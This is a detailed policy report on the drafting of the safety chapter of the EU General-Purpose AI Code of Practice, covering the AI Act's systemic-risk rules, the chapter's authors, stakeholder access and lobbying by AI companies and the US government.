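# How researchers, nonprofits and companies shaped the safety chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

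## The EU's rules for the most capable AI models and the purpose of the Code

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every provider, meaning any company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The third chapter, on safety and security (the safety chapter), concerns only "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts wrote that chapter over nine months, while hundreds of organisations sent comments and the companies it would apply to pressed for changes. The AI Act gives very little detail, which left a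 lot to argue about.

### Which models carry the extra duties

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it deals with AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers the models inside those products. Article 3(63), as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of different tasks, and can go into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before their release.

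Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* offers a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows for exceptions, both among models that meet the test and among those that don't. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

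Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

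Nobody can measure high-impact capabilities directly, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy and presumes a model has them once the total exceeds 10^25 operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^25.

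A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most capable. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting the presumption does not delay them. Releasing the model as open source does not remove the duties.

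Article 3(65) defines systemic risk itself, by three conditions:

- The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

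The definition doesn't list particular dangers. Help with building a biological weapon is an obvious candidate. Discrimination or damage to public debate might also qualify if "fundamental rights" and "society" are read broadly. But the word "specific" supports a narrower reading, because a harm that much weaker models can also cause is arguably not a systemic risk.

The experts who wrote the safety chapter, known as the chairs, wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. Their statement on the final text, included in the copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models in scope. The chairs also warned that a fixed threshold would become outdated, citing estimates that hundreds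 of models would pass it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computation, or give providers a quick way to contest it.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026. As training budgets grow, companies well behind the frontier may become subject to rules that the chairs wrote for the most advanced developers.

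### The four duties in Article 55

The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Article 55 in full. Its first paragraph requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to do four things:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a record of the results;
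- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- (d) ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

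The article gives little guidance beyond this. It doesn't specify which tests a company should use to evaluate a model, or whether its own staff or outsiders should run them. The mitigation requirement also leaves open how much risk is too much and whether a company must ever hold a model back.

The duty to report incidents has no deadline in days. It also fits awkwardly with the Act's definitions, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company that supplies only the model has to work out when it must report a failure in someone else's product. Article 55 also requires "adequate" cybersecurity without specifying which attacker a provider should prepare for,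 and protection against a foreign intelligence service costs far more than protection against a lone criminal.

Article 55 does not mention company safety policies, whistleblowers or the publication of risk assessments, although these matters took up much of the drafting of the Code.

### A voluntary code with limited legal effect

The legislators left the detail to a code of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, must encourage and help people to draw up codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code should identify the type and nature of systemic risks, and set out measures and procedures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability. The AI Office may invite providers to participate, and civil society organisations, academics, independent experts and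 others "may support the process". Article 56 does not specify who should write the code, and the AI Office gave that job to the chairs.

The Commission could set common rules itself if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged it inadequate. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had to consider whether the Commission's rules would be worse. The AI Office needed a text that companies would accept, because a voluntary code achieves very little without signatories.

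No company has to sign the Code. One that does (a signatory) may use it under Article 55(2) to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard. Authorities will presume that a provider following a harmonised standard complies with the duties the standard covers, but signatories to the Code get no such "presumption of conformity". The Code's objectives, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, contain the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

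Lawmakers confirmed this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recital 41 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The package also removed the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, still listed such approval as a possible next step.

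The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, published favourable assessments of the Code's adequacy on 1 August 2025. Article 56 provides for key performance indicators "as appropriate", and the final Code has no formal ones. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission noted their absence but found the reporting commitments adequate for now.

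A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The rule applies to each chapter separately. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

The Commission offers signatories of the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. It also promised that in the first year the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment.

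### From the first draft to enforcement

The chairs produced three drafts and a final text in just under eight months. The drafts differ so much in structure that clause numbers often don't match from one to the next.

| Text | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | One document of 36 pages, divided into measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | One document of 66 pages, divided into commitments, measures and key performance indicators |
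| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents; 16 of the 18 commitments are for models with systemic risk |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters; the safety chapter has ten commitments |

Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, nine months after the Act entered into force. The final text came more than two months late, leaving companies about three weeks to study it before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

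For the first year, the duties were legally binding but the AI Office could not enforce them. Its enforcement powers, which include fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change Articles 51 and 55 or the dates for general-purpose models.

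### The ten commitments of the safety chapter

In the final text, a signatory to the safety chapter commits to the following:

1. **Safety and Security Framework:** write, follow and update a document (the Framework) that describes how the company keeps systemic risks acceptable.
2. **Systemic risk identification:** work out which systemic risks the model could create, and develop scenarios for each.
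3. **Systemic risk analysis:** study each risk through model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring after release.
4. **Systemic risk acceptance determination:** set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed with the model only if it meets them.
5. **Safety mitigations:** put in place safeguards, such as input filters or training the model to refuse certain requests, that hold up against attempts to defeat them.
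6. **Security mitigations:** protect the model and its infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
7. **Safety and Security Model Reports:** before release, give the AI Office a document (the Model Report) that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable.
8. **Systemic risk responsibility allocation:** assign responsibility and resources for managing risk inside the company, and promote a healthy risk culture.
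9. **Serious incident reporting:** track, document and report serious incidents involving the model.
10. **Additional documentation and transparency:** keep records for the AI Office, and publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where necessary.

Under Commitments 2 to 6, a signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its Framework. If a risk is too high, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process, and it may not proceed until it determines that the risks are acceptable. It must complete the full process at least once before placing a model on the market. The signatory writes the acceptance criteria itself, within limits that the chapter sets, and must justify them to the AI Office.

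The safety chapter expands some of Article 55's duties much more than others. Commitment 9 details the duty to report incidents, and Commitment 6 details the duty of cybersecurity. Model evaluation has one measure within Commitment 3 and its own appendix. Most of the rest elaborates a single clause, Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

The third draft had spread this material over sixteen commitments. *The final General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, describes the reduction to ten as "significant streamlining". Part of the reduction came from merging commitments, so judging how much the chairs gave up between March and July 2025 requires comparing individual clauses, not just counting commitments.

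## Who wrote the safety chapter and who had access to the authors

Nine independent experts wrote the safety chapter. The AI Office appointed them in September 2024 to draft the Code, along with four others who wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright. The office divided systemic risk among three working groups, each with a chair and two vice-chairs. At the start of the work, the European Commission listed their posts in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

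| Working group | Author | Post in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (chair) | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna |
| Risk assessment | Marta Ziosi | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Risk assessment | Alexander Zacherl | Independent systems designer |
| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute |
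| Technical mitigation | Daniel Privitera | Executive director of the KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin |
| Technical mitigation | Nitarshan Rajkumar | PhD candidate, University of Cambridge |
| Governance | Marietje Schaake (chair) | Fellow at two Stanford centres, for cyber policy and for human-centred AI |
| Governance | Anka Reuel | PhD candidate, Stanford University |
| Governance | Markus Anderljung | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security, a US think tank |

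Seven of the nine came from EU countries, but six worked at universities or think tanks in Britain, Canada or the United States. None of the nine was a lawyer, though Schaake had firsthand experience of EU lawmaking as a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019.

Several of them had helped make AI safety a matter for governments. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, chaired the International AI Safety Report, in which 75 experts reviewed the evidence on AI risks with support from 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Privitera was its lead writer. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, while both were also drafting the Code. Rajkumar co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while advising Britain's technology secretary. Zacherl helped build the institute's research team and its team for evaluating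 autonomous systems, and had earlier worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

The authors also had ties to research nonprofits. Privitera founded the KIRA Center, Ziosi founded a nonprofit called AI for People, and Anderljung had been deputy director of GovAI, which studies how to govern advanced AI.

These careers make it harder to trace who influenced the chapter. A drafter who had spent years on model evaluations or company safety policies did not need a nonprofit to suggest them. Drafters could also bring ideas from their own published research into the Code, and no survey response would record it.

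### How the AI Office chose the authors

Academics and other independent experts could volunteer to lead a working group through the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which ran from 30 July to 25 August. The AI Office judged applicants on their expertise, their ability to do the job and their independence. The role was unpaid, and the AI Office warned of weekly commitments and intensive periods of work until April 2025, so the terms favoured people whose employers could spare them.

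The independence rule barred chairs from having any "financial interest or other interest" that might affect their impartiality. Applicants had to declare direct and indirect interests, and the AI Office could publish the declarations. Because the rule was aimed at conflicts of interest, neither a long record of arguing for AI regulation nor a past job at an AI company disqualified an applicant.

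Before the names were announced, an opinion piece in Euronews (2024) urged the AI Office to choose on merit and to look for people who had run committees at European or international level. On 24 September, six days before the kick-off meeting, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that three lawmakers were questioning how the Commission was making the appointments. When the Commission presented the thirteen, it cited geographical diversity and gender balance alongside expertise and independence.

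The AI Office had also planned to have one chair coordinate the whole text, but it never did, and the three chapters diverged in style and structure.

### How much freedom the chairs had

The chairs wrote the drafts, although Article 56 gives independent experts like them a supporting role. The AI Office asked them to combine all participants' comments into a text that would reflect the submissions "as far as possible" and still implement the law convincingly. Nobody voted on the drafts, so the chairs could adopt a measure that most participants disliked or drop one that most wanted.

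The chairs explained their approach at the front of each draft. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they wrote that the provisions of the AI Act had been their main guide, and that they had also drawn on AI governance research, international approaches and the expertise of working group members. Of their six drafting principles, proportionality had the most consequences for the safety chapter. Under this principle, a measure had to be suitable and necessary for its purpose without being excessively burdensome, and measures should be stricter where the risk was greater or where severe harm was uncertain. The chairs suggested "if-then" rules as one way to do this, so that a model with a certain capability would need certain safeguards. They also included open questions throughout the draft to steer the feedback.

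The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published five weeks after the first, added "industry best practice" and the experience of providers to the sources that the chairs acknowledged. It also added a seventh principle, that the Code should recognise less burdensome methods if they achieve equal or better safety. Both additions favour companies that already had their own safety practices. The chairs also acknowledged legal advice from the AI Office, which therefore contributed to the text as well as the procedure.

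Some lawyers thought the arrangement improper. A critique on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the drafting process conflicted with the procedural requirements of EU law and that the third draft went beyond the obligations in the Act. The author mainly worried that the Commission would exceed its implementing powers by approving the text. That objection is much weaker now that the Commission no longer has the power to approve it.

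### One drafting round, from December 2024 to March 2025

The process had four rounds of feedback, one in the first consultation and one on each of the three drafts.

1. **Draft and survey.** The AI Office published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and opened an online survey the same day. Participants had until 15 January, with Christmas in between, to comment on 66 pages.
2. **Working group meetings.** According to the schedule in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the group on technical mitigation would meet on Monday 13 January, the group on risk assessment on Wednesday and the group on governance on Thursday. The survey closed on the Wednesday, so nobody could use it to respond to what they heard in the governance meeting.
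3. **Provider workshops.** Companies met the chairs in the week of 20 January, after the deadline for written comments. The chairs also met representatives of the member states.
4. **Summary plenary.** All participants could attend a closing meeting on 27 January.
5. **Next draft.** The third draft, due in the week of 17 February, came out on 11 March.

The chairs counted 336 submissions in this round and had about eight weeks after the survey closed to deal with them. In the previous round, they had only three weeks between the deadline for comments on the first draft, noon on 28 November, and the publication of the second draft. In that time they had to read 354 submissions, expand the text to nearly twice its length, and give presentations to the AI Board and the European Parliament. They admitted that they had not dealt with everything.

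### How many people took part

The published figures count different things, which is one reason why people on both sides could complain about the balance.

| What the figure counts | Number | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the first consultation, which closed in September 2024 | 427 | The chairs |
| People at the kick-off meeting on 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 | European Commission |
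| Written submissions on the first draft | 354 | The chairs |
| Written submissions on the second draft | 336 | The chairs |

The Commission generally spoke of about 1,000 participants. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) puts the number of stakeholders at more than 1,400 by the time of the final text.

None of these totals is broken down into industry and civil society. The closest thing to a breakdown comes from an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying. *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025, reported that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen US companies made up almost half of the list for the provider workshops, so that list must have had a little over 30 names. Model providers were therefore about 8% of the organisations. The other 350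 or so included rights groups, academics, European companies and trade bodies, which the investigation did not count separately.

### What providers could do and what everyone else could do

Every participant could join any working group, attend its online meetings and send written comments. To qualify, a civil society organisation needed a presence in the EU and had to show that it represented the people it spoke for. Academics needed only relevant expertise and took part as individuals.

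Providers had all of this plus their own workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced that companies would discuss the text with the chairs, who would ask guiding questions, some based on what the companies had submitted. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the Commission's timetable, the workshops had reached their fourth set by late March 2025.

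The working group meetings allowed much less discussion. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool where audiences vote on which questions they want answered, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Sources told the two campaign groups that it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation that works on free expression, said that the meetings had no chat function and that participants could react to a speaker only with emojis. Participants could not unmute themselves. The Commission says the meetings included spoken feedback, questions to the chairs and interactive polls. Both descriptions can be true because participants could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document they wanted to speak about.

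Civil society organisations repeatedly asked for their own workshop and got one after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

The AI Office had promised to make up for the closed provider workshops by sending minutes to all participants. Sources told the campaign groups that it had not sent them. The European Commission later listed five sets of workshop minutes among its documents, so minutes do exist. For its next AI code, on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission published the minutes of the working group meetings and a list of participants on its website.

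### Google's complaint and the campaigners' complaint

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, similarly described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". That description exaggerates civil society's role in the safety chapter, since most of its authors held university posts and only one ran a nonprofit.

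The campaign groups argued the opposite, that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" (quoted in Euronews, 2025). Google was right about the headcount, but a company in a workshop with about 30 others has a far better chance of changing an author's mind than an organisation competing with hundreds of people for one of ten questions. The campaigners have the better case on that measure. The Commission later denied that technology companies had more access than others, but this is hard to reconcile with its own invitations, which offered providers the workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

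The extra access may have been fair, since the Act gives providers a stronger role than other groups, only they can sign the Code, and they know their models best. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank active on the safety chapter, called the arrangement a possible compromise because the AI Office had included civil society, which the Act didn't require, and had given providers direct access. The chairs could also meet anyone else who asked.

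The case against the process became stronger towards the end, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The published procedure did not provide for this.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl campaign against corporate influence and relied partly on anonymous insiders, but their description of the workshops matches the official pages. Their larger conclusion is that privileged access weakened the Code. That conclusion needs evidence about particular clauses, because the companies could also apply pressure in other ways, above all by threatening not to sign.

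### The dispute over the contractors

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. The campaign groups found that all three had ties to companies that the Code would cover.

- **Wavestone** announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code.
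- **Intellera** had belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
- **CEPS** counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups argued Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders with conflicting interests that might affect their work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict and that the Commission has wide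 discretion in hiring consultants, but that the ties could still be a political problem.

The contractors mostly handled communications, prepared meetings and collected questions. But insiders said that they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting, and the AI Office's call had mentioned "consolidating inputs" as a possible task. Each draft received more than 300 submissions, so whoever summarised them could affect which points the authors noticed. The campaigners did not identify any comment that the contractors left out or any clause that changed as a result. Wavestone declined to say which tasks it had carried out, and the other two contractors did not answer the campaigners' questions.

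### The nonprofits, and the one that left

The nonprofits that worked on the safety chapter fall roughly into two camps. One is concerned mainly with the dangers of very capable models and includes The Future Society, Pour Demain, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, a French organisation that works on measurable risk management for AI companies. These groups generally wanted firm duties that outsiders could check, and they wanted the Commission not to back down. Oueslati, who works at The Future Society, and Nemitz, a former Commission official, urged the Commission to stop judging success by company signatures. They pointed out that it could adopt the Code without the companies' consent, possibly in a stricter form. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that the Commission's efforts to be business-friendly were "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

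Digital rights groups made up the other camp. Article 19 and CDT Europe, the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, wanted threats to fundamental rights to count as systemic risks that every signatory must assess. A group of civil society organisations wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to protest that the third draft made voluntary any measures against rights abuses, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations. They also objected to leaving assessment to the companies that build products on the models. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch nonprofit that promotes responsible AI, sent comments on all three safety working groups and listed what it saw as critical omissions. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, submitted *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* (2024) to the first consultation.

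Both camps opposed weakening the text, but strict rules on biological weapons and loss of control could satisfy much of the first camp and still disappoint the second. Both camps were also short of staff. Many organisations had one or two people to follow the whole process, and a member of one AI governance nonprofit said the big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society groups together.

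Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, had quit the process by the end of April 2025. It had warned about the risks that deepfakes, propaganda and false information from language models pose to people's right to reliable information. Other organisations considered leaving too, but most stayed. One representative told the campaign groups, "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it," but also feared that the minimum standards would fall further if civil society was absent.

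### What can show that someone influenced a clause

Documenting influence on a clause requires a dated request, a later change that matches it, and evidence linking the two, such as an explanation from the chairs. Without that link, the influence is only plausible. Each of the four kinds of evidence available has a weakness.

Matching wording is persuasive evidence when the words are unusual. Google and Microsoft used identical language to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk, and it became one in the third draft. This is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they swayed the chairs, who may have had other reasons for the change. Shared wording can also come from a common source, since the chairs, the companies and the nonprofits were all reading the same AI Act and research.

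The timing of a change can also mislead about who caused it. ALLAI's comments on the first draft raised the question of trustworthiness in the Code's title and high-level principles. In the second draft, the principle on supporting "the AI safety ecosystem" had become one on "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI". ALLAI may have caused that change, but the first draft received 354 submissions, and others could easily have made the same point. The chairs also warned against reading too much into the second draft. They wrote that they might not have reached the unchanged passages yet, and that they might still remove suggestions they had adopted.

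Leaked papers show what a company wanted and when, but not whether the chapter's authors read them. The Google and Microsoft papers that the campaigners obtained were addressed to member states. Journalists and campaigners look for large companies' papers, so a request from a small nonprofit or a foreign government is less likely to surface.

Insiders' accounts can supply the missing connection, but most insiders who have spoken took part on one side of the argument, and many spoke anonymously. The provider workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The chairs know the most, but they signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

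The written feedback would settle many of these questions, but most of it has never been published. Some organisations, such as ALLAI and Homo Digitalis, put their own comments online, which makes their requests easier to trace. In December 2025 a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, asked the Commission for the rest through AsktheEU, a website that publishes requests for EU documents. The correspondence gives approximate counts of what the Commission holds. There are 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 forms on the first draft, and two sets of forms on each later draft, one for general comments and one for the working group on risk assessment. The general forms fell from 229 on the second draft to 158 on the third, and the risk assessment forms fell from 150 to 107. The total is about 1,400 documents, and the Commission asked Carvalho to narrow the request to 15.

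## What AI companies asked for and how they pressed for it

Companies commented on the first draft mostly through the consultation and the provider workshops. They began to complain more openly in January 2025. Early that month, eight digital-sector lobby groups told the Commission that the Code would impose "additional requirements of a political or legislative nature" that the AI Act did not contain, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe. Over the next six months, the companies repeated that argument to the press, national governments and the US administration.

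### Public criticism around the Paris summit

On 4 February, while the chairs were revising the second draft, Meta's new head of global policy, Joel Kaplan, attacked it by video at an event Meta hosted in Brussels. He called the rules "frankly, unworkable" and said Meta would not sign the draft as it stood (Kroet, 2025, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*). He also complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models. Meta had a particular interest in those models because it let anyone download its Llama models and had little control over them afterwards.

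Google was more careful. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, called the Code a "step in the wrong direction" and objected to its demands on copyright and third-party testing (Haeck, 2025, *EU rules for advanced AI are step in wrong direction, Google says*). But he said it was "too soon to tell" whether Google would sign, and hinted that the AI Action Summit, about to begin in Paris, could be pivotal.

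At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" AI. Commissioner Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", which Corporate Europe Observatory read as a response to Meta and Google. It may have been one, but the Commission had other reasons to sound friendly to business. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, links the Commission's plans to cut red tape for AI to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's innovation gap.

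### Papers for national governments

The companies also lobbied the member states, which would help assess the finished Code. The best record comes from Germany, where lobbyists file their papers in a public register, the Lobbyregister. The dates below come from its entries for Google, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2024), and Microsoft, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024).

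| Date | Company | Recipient in Germany | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Google | Economy ministry | 11 pages |
| 13 December 2024 | Microsoft | Economy ministry | 4 pages |
| 15 January 2025 | Google | Economy ministry | 102 pages |
| 10 February 2025 | Microsoft | Economy ministry | Two papers, 10 and 2 pages |
| 17 February 2025 | Google | Finance ministry, members of parliament | Three papers, 7, 2 and 1 pages |
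| 25 February 2025 | Google | Digital ministry | 7 pages |
| 8 April 2025 | Microsoft | Economy ministry | 5 pages |
| 6 and 23 June 2025 | Microsoft | Economy ministry | Two papers, 8 and 3 pages |

Google sent its 102 pages on the day the survey on the second draft closed, and both companies kept writing to Berlin while the chairs prepared the third draft. Some of Microsoft's papers may not concern the Code, because its entry covers the whole AI Act.

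On 25 February, Google sent *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by several model providers that was marked confidential. The companies expected the third draft to be close to the final one and went through the second draft measure by measure, saying what they wanted removed. They thanked the chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft.

The second draft, published in December, limited outside assessment before release to certain cases and made clear that this was not a "de facto preapproval" regime, as Laura Caroli noted in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, written for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The draft also specified that reporting an incident was not an admission of wrongdoing. The chairs made these concessions weeks before Kaplan's speech, so his threat cannot explain them. The same draft was stricter in other places. It asked companies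 to reassess their Frameworks every six months instead of every year, as in the first draft.

### The letter from the US government

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the Code as then drafted. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* cites a person familiar with the letter, who said it called the Code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole. The US government also offered to make its technology experts available to EU officials. MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* describes the letter as a démarche, a formal diplomatic representation, that asked the EU to pause the Act or at least fix its flaws.

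It is unclear whether the companies prompted the letter. Kaplan had said in February that the US administration was ready to defend American technology companies and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience". This shows that Meta meant to seek the administration's help, and the US government's complaints closely resembled the companies' own. But the administration was already in a wider dispute with the EU over digital rules and fines, and it could have written the letter without being asked.

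The companies stayed involved in the drafting. An AI Office official said in May that US companies were "very proactive" and that their attitude had not changed with the change of administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

### Calls to pause the AI Act

By May, Meta wanted a pause in the implementation of the AI Act and more time before enforcement, as well as changes to the Code, according to its entry in the German lobby register, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025). Meta sent its paper to the digital ministry on 19 May, to members of parliament on 23 May and to the economy ministry on 13 June.

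On 26 June, CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, publicly made the same demand to postpone the law. Its senior vice president, Daniel Friedlaender, argued that critical parts of the Act were "still missing just weeks before rules kick in", as Reuters reported. The Code was one of those parts. The AI Office official said the Commission had missed the May deadline because participants asked for longer consultations, but did not say which participants.

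On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on some obligations, including those for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Their support made the demand look less American. The Commission refused, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Reuters there would be no grace period and no pause, according to *Tech companies protest in vain*. The campaign for delay had more success with the rules for high-risk AI systems, which EU lawmakers later postponed.

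### Access to the late text

While the trade groups were asking for a pause, a few US companies were apparently holding bilateral meetings and reading the nearly finished Code. Nemitz and Oueslati reported this on 30 June. They thought it endangered the whole process because the Commission was putting those companies' interests ahead of the other participants' views.

Members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint after publication. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes a letter in which they objected that "most providers reportedly received the full text" while nobody had consulted Parliament on significant late changes. They alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute and the provisions on risk assessment and mitigation to be weakened.

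The two accounts support each other, but neither comes from someone who says they were in the meetings, and the lawmakers' use of "reportedly" suggests they were relying on other people. The Commission's denial of favouritism responded to the campaigners' April investigation, so it does not settle what happened in June. Early access would have let providers object to particular sentences without anyone else being able to respond. Showing that they used it to change a clause would require the version they saw and their comments on it.

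### Whether the drafts went beyond the AI Act

The companies relied on this argument more than any other, and it is partly correct. None of the four duties in Article 55 mentions outside testers. Microsoft pointed out in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that Recital 114 of the Act lets providers test internally or externally, as appropriate. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, help to interpret its articles but create no duties.

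Microsoft used recitals rather selectively. In February it had complained, in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, that the copyright provisions confused recitals with enforceable obligations. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since using a recital to read a duty narrowly is different from using one to create a new duty. But "as appropriate" also allows a code to specify when external testing is appropriate.

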